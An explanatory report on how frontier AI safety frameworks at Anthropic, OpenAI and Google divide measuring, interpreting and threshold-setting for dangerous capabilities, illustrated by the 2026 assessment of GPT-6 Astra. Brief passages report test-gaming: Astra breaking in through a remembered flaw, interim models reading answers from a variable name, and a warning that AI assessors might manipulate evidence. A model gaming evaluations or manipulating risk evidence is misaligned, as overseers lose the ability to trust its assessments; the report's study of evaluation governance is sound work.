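# Who measures, who interprets and who sets the thresholds in frontier AI safety frameworks

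## Measuring, interpreting and setting thresholds: three separate jobs

A frontier AI safety framework is a published policy in which a company that builds highly capable AI models sets out what it will do if a model becomes dangerous. The policy names a few kinds of severe harm, most often cyberattacks, biological weapons and AI that automates AI research. For each, it describes a capability threshold, a level of ability at which the company must have stronger safeguards, such as tighter security around the model or limits on who may use it. The first of these policies dates from September 2023. By December 2025 twelve companies had one, and nine of the policies contained capability thresholds, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The policies were voluntary at first, but California's Senate Bill 53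 now requires large developers to publish how they define and assess their thresholds.

A threshold has no effect until someone finds that a model has reached it. Someone must first set the threshold, someone must test the model, and someone must interpret the results. In principle, interpretation could require almost no judgement. Ahead of its AI Safety Summit, the UK government's *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety* (2023) advised companies to tie thresholds to observations so specific that different observers with the same information would agree whether a model had met them. The government acknowledged in the same document that the science of testing was too young to do this reliably for every risk, and suggested that companies also draw on wider evidence. Three years later, deciding whether a test score means that a model has reached a threshold still takes much judgement, so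 it matters who makes that decision.

### One model from test to release

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, went through the whole process in about a month. The governing policy, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, has two capability levels. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes High capability as that which could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical capability as that which could open unprecedented ones. Models at both levels need adequate safeguards before release, and Critical models also need them during development.

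In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it fits either of two descriptions. It may be able, with no person helping, to find unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems" and to build working attacks on them, of every degree of severity. Or it may be able to devise and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target from start to finish, given only a broad goal. (A hardened system has extra defences against intrusion.)

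On the night of 6 August, after a few days of internal tests, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out the Critical level. The evidence was preliminary, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), but the company immediately paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls and began monitoring everything the model did as an agent.

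OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes further testing. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in V8, the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. OpenAI distrusted the score because the model may have seen these flaws in its training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the intended flaw but broke in through a different one it recalled from memory. The company therefore built a new version of the test from more recently disclosed flaws. Its security experts also had Astra attack a widely used browser and an operating-system kernel, supervising for safety but giving no hints. Astra compromised the browser after 29 hours, but that build turned out to lack some production defences, and Astra needed another 12 hours to compromise the official release. It compromised the kernel in less than 12 hours. Irregular, an outside security firm, set 226 challenges in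 real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 of them, and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

On 1 September, OpenAI announced its determination, the formal finding on whether a model has reached a threshold. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that Astra met the Critical threshold. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation on the safeguards, and the company's leadership judged them sufficient. OpenAI released the model on 3 September, at first limiting its most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers.

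### The choices inside each job

Measurement produces the scores. Whoever does it chooses the tasks, how many to set, the conditions under which the model attempts them, and how to mark the answers. A less visible choice is how much effort to put into elicitation, which means drawing out the model's full ability through tools, prompts, computing power or further training. OpenAI calls its results a lower bound because longer runs or more training might have drawn out more. Elicitation has no natural stopping point, but *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), an account of industry practice from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large developers, says the right amount of effort depends on what a realistic attacker could achieve with the money and techniques available.

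How a test is scored can matter as much as the tasks in it. One of Astra's biology tests asks 60 questions about the hands-on knowledge that laboratory work requires. The level of concern is set at the expert baseline of 80%. Astra answered 63% correctly, but it also refused many questions, as it had been trained to do for safety reasons. OpenAI counts refusals as successes to avoid underrating the model, which raises the score to 90%. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tested Astra separately, excludes refused questions from its counts, which would give about 86% on this test. Both adjusted scores are above the 80% threshold, while the raw score is well below it.

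Interpretation turns scores into a determination. It includes the burden of proof, meaning what the interpreter assumes when the evidence is unclear. Under a rule-out standard, the company treats a threshold as reached unless the evidence shows it has not been. OpenAI's August finding followed this logic. The September finding, that Astra did meet the threshold, was a stronger claim and required more evidence.

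Interpreters also decide how much weight to give each piece of evidence. The Frontier Model Forum says that one of the hardest parts of an assessment is deciding what level of performance would really lower the barriers to an attack. In Astra's case, OpenAI's experts had seen the model defeat a hardened browser and a hardened kernel, while Irregular had seen it fail against every fully hardened target. The threshold refers to "many" systems without giving a number. OpenAI chose the more cautious interpretation, but someone who gave more weight to Irregular's results could have written a defensible report that went no further than "cannot rule out". The biology finding was similarly open to interpretation. Astra scored above the level of concern on three of four tests, and OpenAI treated it as High as a precaution. However, the company suspected that two of those three tests had become too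 easy to be informative. Without them, Astra scored above the level of concern on one of the two remaining tests.

Setting thresholds involves both defining the capability in words and choosing an indicative threshold, a test score fixed in advance as a sign that a model may have reached that capability. For three of Astra's four biology tests at the High level, OpenAI used the score of an expert at the 80th percentile, which was 54% on one test (from 19 scientists) and about 36% on another (from 12). The Frontier Model Forum points out that setting a threshold at expert performance assumes that the risk becomes unacceptable only as models approach that level. At the Critical level, there was often no human score to use. One test asks the model to predict how mutations change a protein's function, and measures success by R², roughly the share of the variation in laboratory results that the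 predictions account for. OpenAI set the threshold at 0.60 after "rounds of internal discussion and a survey of 14 external experts", and called the task difficult and the approach preliminary. Astra scored 0.40, which is below that threshold but would have exceeded a threshold of 0.35.

Thresholds can also change. While Astra was still under assessment, OpenAI said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework because models were approaching or reaching its Critical levels, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The wording of the Critical cyber threshold did not change between the August finding and the release, but OpenAI was revising the framework in the same weeks that it was using it to assess a model.

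Deciding what to do with a model is a fourth job, different in kind from the other three. The people who decide may release the model, delay it, restrict it or stop work on it. The Frontier Model Forum expects them to balance competing priorities and formally accept responsibility for the remaining risk. They can properly weigh benefits and drawbacks when making a decision, but these should not influence a determination, since whether Astra can break into a hardened browser does not depend on the consequences of delaying its release by a month.

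### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a company gives its model 20 hacking tasks and the model solves 13, or 65%. Twenty tasks are a small sample of the similar tasks the company could have set, so the model's true success rate could be much higher or lower. The 95% Wilson interval, a standard way to express this uncertainty, runs from about 43% to about 82%. It contains every true rate *p* for which the observed 65% lies within 1.96 standard errors of *p*, where the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/20).

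If the indicative threshold is 70%, an interpreter who goes by the score alone reports that the model has not reached it. An interpreter who applies a rule-out standard requires the whole interval to lie below 70%. It does not, so this interpreter reports that the company cannot rule the capability out, and the stronger safeguards apply. Under this standard, the company could have ruled the capability out only if the model had solved nine tasks or fewer.

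Now put the threshold at 85% and change nothing else. The interval ends at 82%, so even the stricter interpreter rules the capability out.

Changing only the measurement can also change the outcome, even if the threshold stays at 70%. Suppose an engineer reads through the seven failures, notices that in two of them the model ran out of time while still making progress, and extends the time limit. The model then solves both, raising its score to 15 out of 20, or 75%, with an interval of about 53% to 89%. That score passes the threshold whichever interpreter reads the result.

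| Tasks solved | Indicative threshold | Going by the score alone | Under a rule-out standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 of 20 | 70% | Not reached | Cannot rule out |
| 13 of 20 | 85% | Not reached | Ruled out |
| 15 of 20 | 70% | Reached | Reached |
| 15 of 20 | 85% | Not reached | Cannot rule out |

Each job can change the outcome while the other two stay fixed. The jobs also interact. Under the higher threshold, the model is in the clear if it solves 13 tasks but not if it solves 15. Adding tasks to the test would reduce the room for argument, but slowly. A model that solved 130 of 200 tasks would also score 65%, and its interval would still reach about 71%. The interval also covers only the chance involved in which tasks the company picked. It doesn't account for a time limit that was too short or for tasks that barely resemble a real attack.

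### Motivated interpretation

A competent person could honestly defend any of the readings in the table. That leaves room for motivated interpretation, which means reading ambiguous evidence in favour of the conclusion one has a stake in, often without noticing.

Fraud is different because the person knows the truth and reports something else, as when a team gets 15 and writes down 13. Honest error is different again because it is unrelated to what anyone wants. For example, in one of Astra's tests, the model had to pick out which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target, without knowing how many did. OpenAI found that some interim versions of the model had worked out the number from a variable whose name included "single_true". This error gave the model help it should not have had, which if anything would make it look more dangerous than it was.

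Motivated interpretation can bias a report even when every number in it is true. For example, a team that hopes to release the invented model sees 13 out of 20, which is under 70%, and writes up the result. Had it seen 15, it would have checked whether solutions to any of the tasks were available online. That check is sensible, and so is reading through the failures for time limits that were too short, but the team is biased if it runs only the check that might remove an unwelcome result. A single report will rarely reveal this bias. Over many reports, the team's errors should tend to favour release, whereas honest errors would fall in both directions. An evaluator whose reputation rests on finding dangers has a reason to err the other way.

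Separation of functions means giving measurement, interpretation and threshold-setting to people who do not answer to one another. In 2023 the UK government suggested "thoughtful separation of roles within risk management", but did not say which roles. Separation can correct for the effect of having a stake in the release. An interpreter who gains nothing from a release has less reason to be satisfied with 13, and a threshold-setter with no product to ship has less reason to prefer 85% to 70%. Pre-specification, which means fixing the test, the analysis and the threshold in writing before anyone sees a result, provides part of the same benefit without reassigning anyone. The Frontier Model Forum says it can help prevent confirmation bias and "fishing" for particular results. It adds that evaluators often discover a test's faults only while running it, so fixing a plan beforehand is sometimes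 undesirable.

Giving one job to an independent party does little if the company keeps the other two. If an independent panel interprets the result of 13 out of 20 under a strict rule-out standard, but the company chooses the time limit and the 85% threshold, the panel will clear the model in good faith.

Independence also adds no information. A panel with no stake in the result would still face an interval from 43% to 82%, and would still have to decide how many systems count as "many". It would inherit any unintentional fault in the test unless it had the access and skill to find it. Fraud would be harder, since more people would have to join in or miss it, but still possible. No arrangement of the three jobs binds the people who decide on release. OpenAI's leadership accepted the finding that Astra was Critical but released it anyway, as its framework allows, because it judged the safeguards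 good enough.

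## Who does what in the published frameworks

Companies describe what a dangerous model could do in much more detail than they describe who decides whether a model can do it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, three of the companies with published thresholds, handle that decision very differently. At Anthropic, the chief executive and one other officer approve both the assessment of a model's risks and the plans that follow from it. OpenAI assigns interpretation to a committee. The chief executive appoints its members and can reject its advice. Google's current framework names no person or committee to measure, interpret or set thresholds.

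Anthropic revises its policy most often. It has issued five versions since February 2026, and version 3.4 took effect on 8 July. Google published version 3.1 of its framework on 17 April 2026. Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dates from April 2025, and the rewrite the company announced in August 2026 had apparently not come out by early December.

### Anthropic: two officers at the centre

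The main document under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the Risk Report, which the company publishes every three to six months. It covers every publicly released model and some that Anthropic uses only internally. Subject experts on staff carry out the assessments and draft the report. Other staff comment on any weak methods or missing evidence, and Anthropic usually asks trusted outsiders for comments too. The report and comments then go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee responsible for carrying out the policy. These two make "the ultimate determination" on whether the risk assessment is adequate, and on any development or release plans that depend on it. They then send the report, their decisions and the internal comments to the Board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who choose some of Anthropic's directors.

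The same two people therefore judge the evidence and decide what to do about it. In the Risk Report, Anthropic must discuss whether it believes a model has crossed a threshold and explain whether the model's benefits justify its risks. These are separate items, but the same staff draft them and the same officers approve them.

The Responsible Scaling Officer also proposes changes to the policy, makes judgement calls on what its wording means, reviews major contracts for consistency with it, and receives reports from staff who think the company has broken it. Staff can take such a report to at least one executive who does not answer to the officer, and if the report is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a Board member. About once a year, an outside party reviews whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures, but not whether the company's conclusions were right.

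Changing a threshold takes more people than applying one. The chief executive and the officer propose changes to the policy, and the Board approves them in consultation with the Trust. The thresholds the Board approves are described in words. The original 2023 policy relied on tests that Anthropic specified in advance. The company gave this up in October 2024, explaining that its most accurate tests changed too often for advance Board approval to be practical. The current policy contains no indicative thresholds. One of its thresholds is the ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. The staff and the two officers decide what counts as significant help and which tests would reveal it.

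Crossing a threshold also has fewer automatic consequences than it used to. Since version 3.0, Anthropic has listed for each threshold the measures it plans to take itself and a more ambitious set that it recommends for the whole industry but does not promise to follow alone. If a model has crossed a threshold, the Risk Report discusses whether Anthropic is meeting the industry-wide recommendations. Anthropic can go ahead without meeting them if the report explains why the company considers the risk justified.

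If Anthropic releases a public model between Risk Reports, it must publish a separate analysis if it determines that the model is significantly more capable than every model whose relevant risks it has already analysed in public. The policy does not specify who makes that comparison or who approves the analysis, though the officer's general duties include approving "relevant" release decisions.

### When Anthropic's Board and Trust must approve

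Ordinarily the Board and the Trust see a Risk Report only after the two officers have approved it, but their own approval is required when a marginal risk analysis "plays a major role in a decision to move forward". Such an analysis is an argument that a model adds relatively little danger because other companies' models already impose much of the same risk. Suppose Anthropic's safeguards against misuse in biology were imperfect, but a competitor already sold an equally capable model with weaker ones. Anthropic could argue that holding back its own model would protect hardly anyone. That might be true, but it is also convenient for a company to believe, and companies reasoning this way could bring the whole industry to a high level of risk, one release at a time, so it makes sense to require approval from people further from the product.

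The policy does not specify who judges whether the argument played a major role. In practice, the people who write and approve the report have to make that judgement first. If they present the comparison with competitors as background and base the decision on the strength of the safeguards, the report stays with the two officers.

The Trust gained further powers in April 2026. Anthropic (2026) lists three changes in version 3.2 on its page of policy updates: the Trust can request an outside review of a Risk Report, the choice of reviewers requires its approval, and the company must brief it regularly. The policy does not explicitly give the Trust or the Board the power to reverse an ordinary determination. A company's board can normally overrule its executives anyway, but the policy sets out no procedure for doing so.

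### What triggers an outside review at Anthropic

Anthropic must obtain at least one full external review when a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and its public version is "significantly redacted".

A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and development. Anthropic's models cross this threshold if they become able to replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically. The second condition requires that Anthropic observe or expect progress at double the normal rate, and that automated research plausibly account for a substantial part of the increase, so that progress seems likely to speed up further. The normal rate means both the rate Anthropic would have expected and the fastest rate it has seen over at least three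 generations of models without significant help from AI.

In this definition, doubling the rate of progress means fitting two normal years of progress into one. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power as the year before and their algorithms become three times as efficient, for a combined ninefold gain. At double the rate, the gain in one year would be 9 × 9 = 81, not 18. Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily achieve this, since twice the research effort may not produce twice the progress.

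The second condition is that Anthropic's redactions to the public report are significant. Redactions are significant if they remove information that a reasonable outside safety researcher would consider important, so that someone reading only the public version could not meaningfully judge whether to agree with its conclusions.

Different people judge the two conditions. Any one of the officer, the chief executive, the Board or the Trust can judge that the redaction condition is met, so the Trust could establish it alone. For the capability condition, the policy's only wording is "we conclude". The chief executive and the officer approve the Risk Report, so that conclusion is in effect theirs. They therefore largely decide whether an outsider must examine their own reasoning. They also propose any changes to the threshold's definition, which Anthropic revised in April and July 2026, though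 the Board must agree to them.

Because both conditions must hold, a nearly complete report on a model well past the threshold requires no review. This is reasonable, since any outsider could check the argument. A heavily redacted report on a model just short of the threshold is also exempt, which is harder to defend, because an interpreter with a stake in the answer can most easily err when arguing that a model is just short of the threshold. The Trust can fill this gap by requesting a review even when neither condition holds, but it depends largely on the company's briefings to know when to ask.

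Anthropic requires its reviewers to have experience in evaluating dangerous capabilities, and their organisation may not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for its income or reputation. The organisation, the individuals doing the review and their superiors may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. The individuals and their superiors also may not have close personal relationships with anyone who works there. The reviewers receive the report within a week of the Board and the Trust receiving it, with redactions only where the law or the company's legal rights require them. Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days.

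Under that timetable, the review comes after the two officers' decision. Anthropic says it will try to have reviewers finish before the Board and the Trust consider a report, and may later require this. Reviewers can dispute the analysis, recommend further safeguards and criticise the redactions, but they cannot change the determination or delay a release. They can publish anything except confidential information, including complaints about how Anthropic handled the review.

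The policy also raises the possibility that some of the interpreters will be models. Anthropic warns that once models can automate research, they may do much of the work behind a risk assessment, and the assessors would have to consider whether a model had manipulated the evidence. Anthropic has already given its own model, Claude, a small part in the process. The company's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes a section for Claude's review of the misalignment risk assessment. Such a review may catch errors, but it is no more independent of the company than a review by staff.

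The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, welcomed Risk Reports when Anthropic introduced them, but its *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* concluded that they "still largely rely on self-reporting". The Trust gained new powers after version 3.0, which weakens the criticism somewhat but does not change who conducts or approves the assessment.

### OpenAI: a committee that advises the chief executive

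OpenAI separates the steps more clearly. The process starts with a threat model, which describes how a capability could lead to severe harm and sets the capability thresholds. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from across the company, reviews and approves each threat model. OpenAI does not say who writes them.

"Our team", which the framework does not describe further, then develops or adopts automated evaluations. Each evaluation has an indicative threshold, but the framework does not specify who sets it. Someone the framework does not name compiles the results in a Capabilities Report, along with any observations that affect how to interpret them, and submits the report to the Safety Advisory Group.

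The group's main options are then to determine that the model has crossed a capability threshold, determine that it has not, or ask for what OpenAI calls a deep dive. A deep dive might involve human experts trying to draw out dangerous behaviour, laboratory studies, or tests by an outside organisation. The group considers the indicative thresholds but is not bound by them, because its determination also rests on "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". If no automated test has reached its indicative threshold, the group may end its assessment there. The framework does not specify what evidence the group would need to clear a model that had reached one.

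This gives one committee two of the three jobs. The committee approves the thresholds and later determines whether a model has crossed them. It also judges whether the safeguards are good enough and decides whether the framework applies to a model when that is unclear.

OpenAI's framework defines leadership as one person, either the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. Leadership appoints the group's members and chair, and chooses whether to reappoint members after each one-year term. The chair makes any final decisions the group needs to make. Leadership can approve or reject the group's recommendations, and can also decide without the group. OpenAI explains this by saying that the group cannot "filibuster".

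A power to decide without the committee can be useful because a dangerous flaw may require action within hours, and it would be dangerous if the committee could block every decision by failing to meet. But the power is not limited to emergencies, for which the framework has a separate fast-track procedure. Nothing in the framework prevents the removal of a member who keeps finding that models have crossed thresholds.

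The wording also leaves it unclear whose determination is final. In the chapter on measuring capabilities, the group determines whether a model has crossed a threshold. In the appendix on decision-making, it assesses capabilities and makes recommendations, and leadership makes "all final decisions". A chief executive who disagreed with a finding that a model was Critical might therefore be able to accept the finding but release the model anyway, on the ground that the safeguards suffice, or to replace the finding, so that the framework no longer required those safeguards. OpenAI has committed to documenting the group's decisions and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary, so a reversal would probably leave some trace within the company.

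The Board has the clearest power to overrule in any of the three frameworks. Its Safety and Security Committee can look into the process, review decisions and demand reports from leadership. If necessary, the Board can reverse a decision or order a different course. But leadership can release a model, even a Critical one, without anyone's approval, so the Board must learn of a problem early enough to intervene.

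Changes to the framework also don't need the Board's approval. The Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes and makes a recommendation, then leadership decides through the ordinary decision-making process. At Anthropic, by contrast, the chief executive can propose a new threshold but cannot adopt it without the Board's approval.

### OpenAI's second framework

Since May 2026 OpenAI has had a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. In introducing it, OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as still "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. The two overlap a good deal. The newer document's top tier for cyberattacks has almost the same wording as the Critical threshold in the Preparedness Framework, and it refers readers to the older document for details of how the company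 decides on a release.

The procedure for changing it is different, though. Seven parties may propose an update:

- the Safety Advisory Group
- the Head of Safety Systems
- the Head of Preparedness
- the Chief Information Security Officer
- the Chief Compliance Officer
- the General Counsel
- executive leadership

The legal department runs the update process and determines which updates the document needs to stay adequate. Material updates go "for oversight" to the Safety and Security Committee and to the board of OpenAI Ireland Limited, the subsidiary responsible for OpenAI's models under EU law. OpenAI must publish the changes and its reasons for them within 30 days. The passage is headed "update and approval process", but it does not identify who approves an update.

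OpenAI now has two nearly identical definitions of the most dangerous level of cyber capability and two procedures for changing them. If the rewrite of the Preparedness Framework alters the Critical threshold, the company will have to change the second document too or explain why the definitions differ. The second procedure involves the legal department and an Irish board with duties under EU law. It sets a deadline for publishing the reasons for a change but gives no one outside the company a vote.

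Neither document assigns the testing to a named team. The title of Head of Preparedness suggests that OpenAI's preparedness team has done much of the work, but whether that team still exists is disputed. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team in July 2026, while OpenAI maintains that it remains. Whichever account is right, a company whose framework refers only to "our team" can break up or merge its testing team without departing from the framework, and readers of the framework would have no reason to notice.

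Outsiders do some of the measuring, as Irregular and SecureBio did for Astra. But the Preparedness Framework provides for independent evaluation of capabilities only if OpenAI decides a release warrants deeper testing, and then only "when available and feasible". In November 2026 OpenAI went further and began hosting assessors from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. According to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, they are to evaluate the alignment of its models, its safeguards and its monitoring systems. The scheme is a pilot, and the published frameworks give these assessors no part in a determination.

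### Google: an unnamed "governance function"

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) applies to models from Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory. Its capability thresholds are called Critical Capability Levels, and in April it added lower thresholds, called Tracked Capability Levels, for harm that would be significant but not severe. In almost every sentence about testing or interpretation, the subject is "we", who define the levels, run the evaluations and assess how close a model has come to reaching them.

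The exception is the release decision. If a model has reached one of these levels, Google may release it only after "the appropriate governance function" determines that the remaining risk is acceptable. The same rule applies to high-risk internal uses of a model that has reached a level for AI research or misalignment. Google does not say what this function is, who belongs to it or who appoints them. In its three-sentence chapter on governance, Google describes its governance structure as comprehensive and responsibilities within the company as "clearly defined", and mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews, but gives no definitions.

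Version 2.0 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) listed three bodies that might approve the company's response when a model reached an alert threshold: the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council, the Google DeepMind Responsibility and Safety Council, and the Google Trust & Compliance Council. The AGI Safety Council would also periodically review how the company was carrying out the framework. The list began with "such as" and joined its last two items with "and/or", so it did not commit Google to using any particular council for approval, and it did not cover the councils' membership. Still, a reader could ask whether the AGI Safety Council had approved a given plan. Version 3.1 names none of the three, although its list of changes includes a description of the internal governance structure. The councils may still do the same work, but Google no longer publicly commits to it.

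The acknowledgements in the older version also show who set the thresholds, which the framework itself does not. They credit five people with developing it under the leadership of nine others, including Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind. Apollo Research, METR and the UK's AI Safety Institute were among the outside organisations that gave input. The people with overall responsibility for building and releasing the models were therefore closely involved in defining when a model becomes dangerous. Version 3.1 has no acknowledgements.

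### Google's movable alert threshold

An alert threshold is meant to warn Google that a model may reach a Critical Capability Level before the next full assessment. In version 2.0 of the framework, the threshold was tied to a set of tests. In version 3.1, it may also draw on expert assessments and other information, so it does not have to be a score.

When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google assesses how close the model is to the critical level and draws up a response plan. The plan usually consists mainly of safeguards. But if Google judges that the risks remain acceptable and that the model's capabilities "remain distant" from the critical level, the plan "may include updating the alert threshold to ensure the safety buffer remains appropriate".

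In a hypothetical case, Google sets an alert threshold of 60% on a test of hacking skills, and a model scores 65%. The assessors look closely and find that the tasks are much easier than attacks on real systems. They judge the model to be far from the critical level and raise the alert threshold to 80%. The next model scores 75%, which would have prompted another close look under the old threshold but does not under the new one.

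There is a good case for allowing this. Tests often turn out to be easier than their designers expected, and an alert that every new model sets off soon stops being informative. Keeping a bad threshold would waste the assessors' time. Both versions of the framework also allow Google to move alert thresholds the other way if rapid progress makes the safety buffer too small.

Google may move the threshold after seeing the result, which removes most of the benefit of setting it in advance. It does so because it judges that the model is not dangerous, and if that judgement is wrong, moving the threshold also makes the mistake harder to discover. The clause that allows this also fits poorly with Google's glossary, which places alert thresholds "marginally earlier" than critical levels. A model that has reached an alert threshold should therefore seldom be far from the critical level, so each time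 Google uses the clause, it in effect admits that the threshold was in the wrong place. That may be true, but it would be a good reason to have someone other than the assessors confirm it.

Version 2.0 came closer to requiring that. Corporate governance bodies such as the three councils had to review and approve the response plan. If a model was still "quite distant" from a critical level, the plan might add further assessments, but version 2.0 did not mention changing the alert threshold. Version 3.1 adds that option and no longer states who approves the plan. It also contains no alert thresholds and no promise to announce changes to them, so an outsider could not detect a change from the framework alone.

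### The three frameworks compared

The table shows who does each job according to the current texts. "Nobody named" means the company uses only "we" or an equally general term.

| Job | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the capability thresholds | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes | *Nobody named* | *Nobody named* |
| Approving the capability thresholds | Board, in consultation with the Trust | Safety Advisory Group approves the threat models; leadership decides on changes to the framework | *Nobody named* ("appropriate corporate governance bodies" review updates) |
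| Setting indicative or alert thresholds | None in the policy | *Nobody named* | *Nobody named* |
| Running the tests | Internal experts, no team named; outside parties "as appropriate" | *Nobody named* ("our team"); outside parties in some cases | *Nobody named*; outside experts "as needed" |
| Making the determination | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Safety Advisory Group, possibly subject to leadership | *Nobody named* |
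| Deciding on release | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; also Board and Trust if marginal risk plays a major role | Chief executive or a designated person | *Nobody named* ("appropriate governance function") |
| Overruling the decision | *Nobody named* | Board | *Nobody named* |

The companies say less about who measures than about who interprets the results or sets the thresholds. Anthropic gives the most specific description, "internal subject matter experts", which could mean almost anyone on its research staff. A committee that receives a finished report has no say in measurement choices, such as the time limit on a task, unless it asks about them.

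The frameworks also differ in who must review a finding that a model is safe. A company would usually prefer this finding, and if it is wrong, the model may never get the safeguards it needs. OpenAI sends its Safety Advisory Group a Capabilities Report on every model within the framework's scope, whatever the scores. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer approve the whole Risk Report, including any findings that a model has not crossed a threshold. Google's governance function becomes involved mainly once a model has reached a capability level. If the assessment finds that a model has reached none, the framework treats its risk as acceptable and does not require anyone beyond the unnamed assessors to confirm the finding.

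The frameworks differ just as much in how they treat competitors' models. At Anthropic, a decision that relies heavily on marginal risk goes to the Board and the Trust. It is the only one of the three companies whose executives need their directors' consent before using a competitor's model to justify a release. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a comparably dangerous model without comparable protection. It must first judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. The decision goes to the chief executive as usual. Google counts weaker safeguards on other companies' public models as one factor among several when it assesses the misuse risk of a release, and it requires no further approval or announcement.

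## The case for keeping the three jobs with one group of experts

In all three frameworks, people inside the company do most of the measuring, interpreting and threshold-setting. There is a serious case for leaving it that way, because dividing the jobs could take decisions away from the people most likely to get them right. The staff who build a dangerous-capability evaluation know which tasks are too easy, which answers are already on the internet, and how hard anyone tried to draw out the model's full ability. Thresholds written before anyone understands a threat are likely to be wrong. Tests also go out of date quickly, so a separate body might approve tests that the experts had already abandoned.

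Anthropic and OpenAI have both defended parts of this position when explaining changes to their policies, but neither has argued for all of it.

### Why Anthropic stopped asking its Board to approve tests

In October 2024, Anthropic stopped requiring advance Board approval of its tests. Staff instead had to use all the available evidence to make an affirmative case that each model was "sufficiently far" from the capability thresholds. Anthropic explained that predefined tests "may miss emerging risks or be overly conservative". A further, practical reason was that the best tests changed quickly.

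Anthropic dropped other fixed requirements in the same revision. The original policy had set the computing power for elicitation at 1% and required a sixfold buffer between current models and a threshold. Anthropic now asked staff to match the effort a real attacker would make, and to estimate informally how further progress would change the results. It argued that specific methods go out of date as research advances, and that the science was too immature for anyone to know how large the buffer should be. It also stopped requiring a full assessment every three months, because teams had been putting frequent testing ahead of improving the tests.

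One of Anthropic's original thresholds shows the danger of setting them too early. In 2023 the company decided that a model would need stronger safeguards if it was capable of autonomous replication, meaning roughly that it could keep itself running and spread without human help. Anthropic wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats. A year later it concluded that this ability, at the level first described, did not call for those safeguards, and it turned the threshold into a checkpoint that would prompt more testing.

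These are good reasons for not asking a board of directors to approve individual tests. Directors meet occasionally, and few of them could judge whether a set of hacking tasks is any good. But Anthropic compared its new approach only with Board approval. A small standing panel of testing specialists could probably approve a change within days. Anthropic could also have kept pre-specification without involving anyone else. Staff could have recorded each test and the score that would worry them before running it, then recorded any later change and the reason for it. The company gave up both safeguards, although its argument about speed applies mainly to Board approval.

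### OpenAI's "holistic judgment"

OpenAI still sets indicative thresholds in advance, but its Safety Advisory Group may also use the "holistic judgment" its framework calls for to weigh other evidence, such as how robust a test's methods are. Such judgement is needed partly because of the pace of releases. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that OpenAI now improves its models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and so needs automated tests that can keep up. These tests measure stand-ins for the dangerous ability, so OpenAI uses deep dives to check that they measure the right things.

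The assessment of Astra supports this approach. OpenAI's staff distrusted the model's perfect result on ExploitBench, which anyone who only compared scores with thresholds would have accepted. Their judgement led to better evidence and to a finding the company had commercial reasons to avoid.

The same knowledge can also help a company avoid an unwelcome result. Suppose the invented model from earlier solves 15 of its 20 hacking tasks, or 75%, when the indicative threshold is 70%. An engineer then discovers that solutions to four of the tasks it solved are available online. Without those four, the model has solved 11 of 16, or about 69%, which is below the threshold. Removing them is correct, and probably only someone who knew the tasks well would have thought to check. A body that had approved the original 20 would have to accept a misleading score or meet again. But the engineer works for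 a company that wants to release the model, and nobody else can tell whether the engineer would have checked if the model had solved only 13 tasks and was already below the threshold.

### Karnofsky's argument for lowering the stakes

Holden Karnofsky, who worked with METR in 2023 to develop the idea of these policies and later led Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite, has proposed a different way to reduce motivated interpretation, which is to remove the pressure that encourages it. Under the old policy, if Anthropic had declared that a model had crossed one of its next thresholds, for biological weapons or automated AI research, it would in practice have had to pause or slow down on its own. Karnofsky thought this could do the company extreme damage with little public benefit, since competitors would carry on. He described enormous pressure to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities,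 or that safeguards were on track, though he did not think Anthropic had made any unreasonable calls.

His solution was to reduce the consequences of the answer and leave the same people to give it. If a finding of high risk no longer forces a pause, the staff who write a Risk Report have less reason to avoid that finding. GovAI, the research organisation that called Risk Reports a form of self-reporting, describes the old incentive similarly. It says Anthropic had a reason not to declare thresholds crossed, which could mislead the public about the risk.

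Karnofsky also doubts that a clear line exists. In May 2025 Anthropic switched on stronger protections against misuse because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk from chemical and biological weapons was low. More than nine months later, after work that included a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A model's risk can apparently remain uncertain for a long time. An independent panel would have the same evidence and would probably know less about how the company had produced it.

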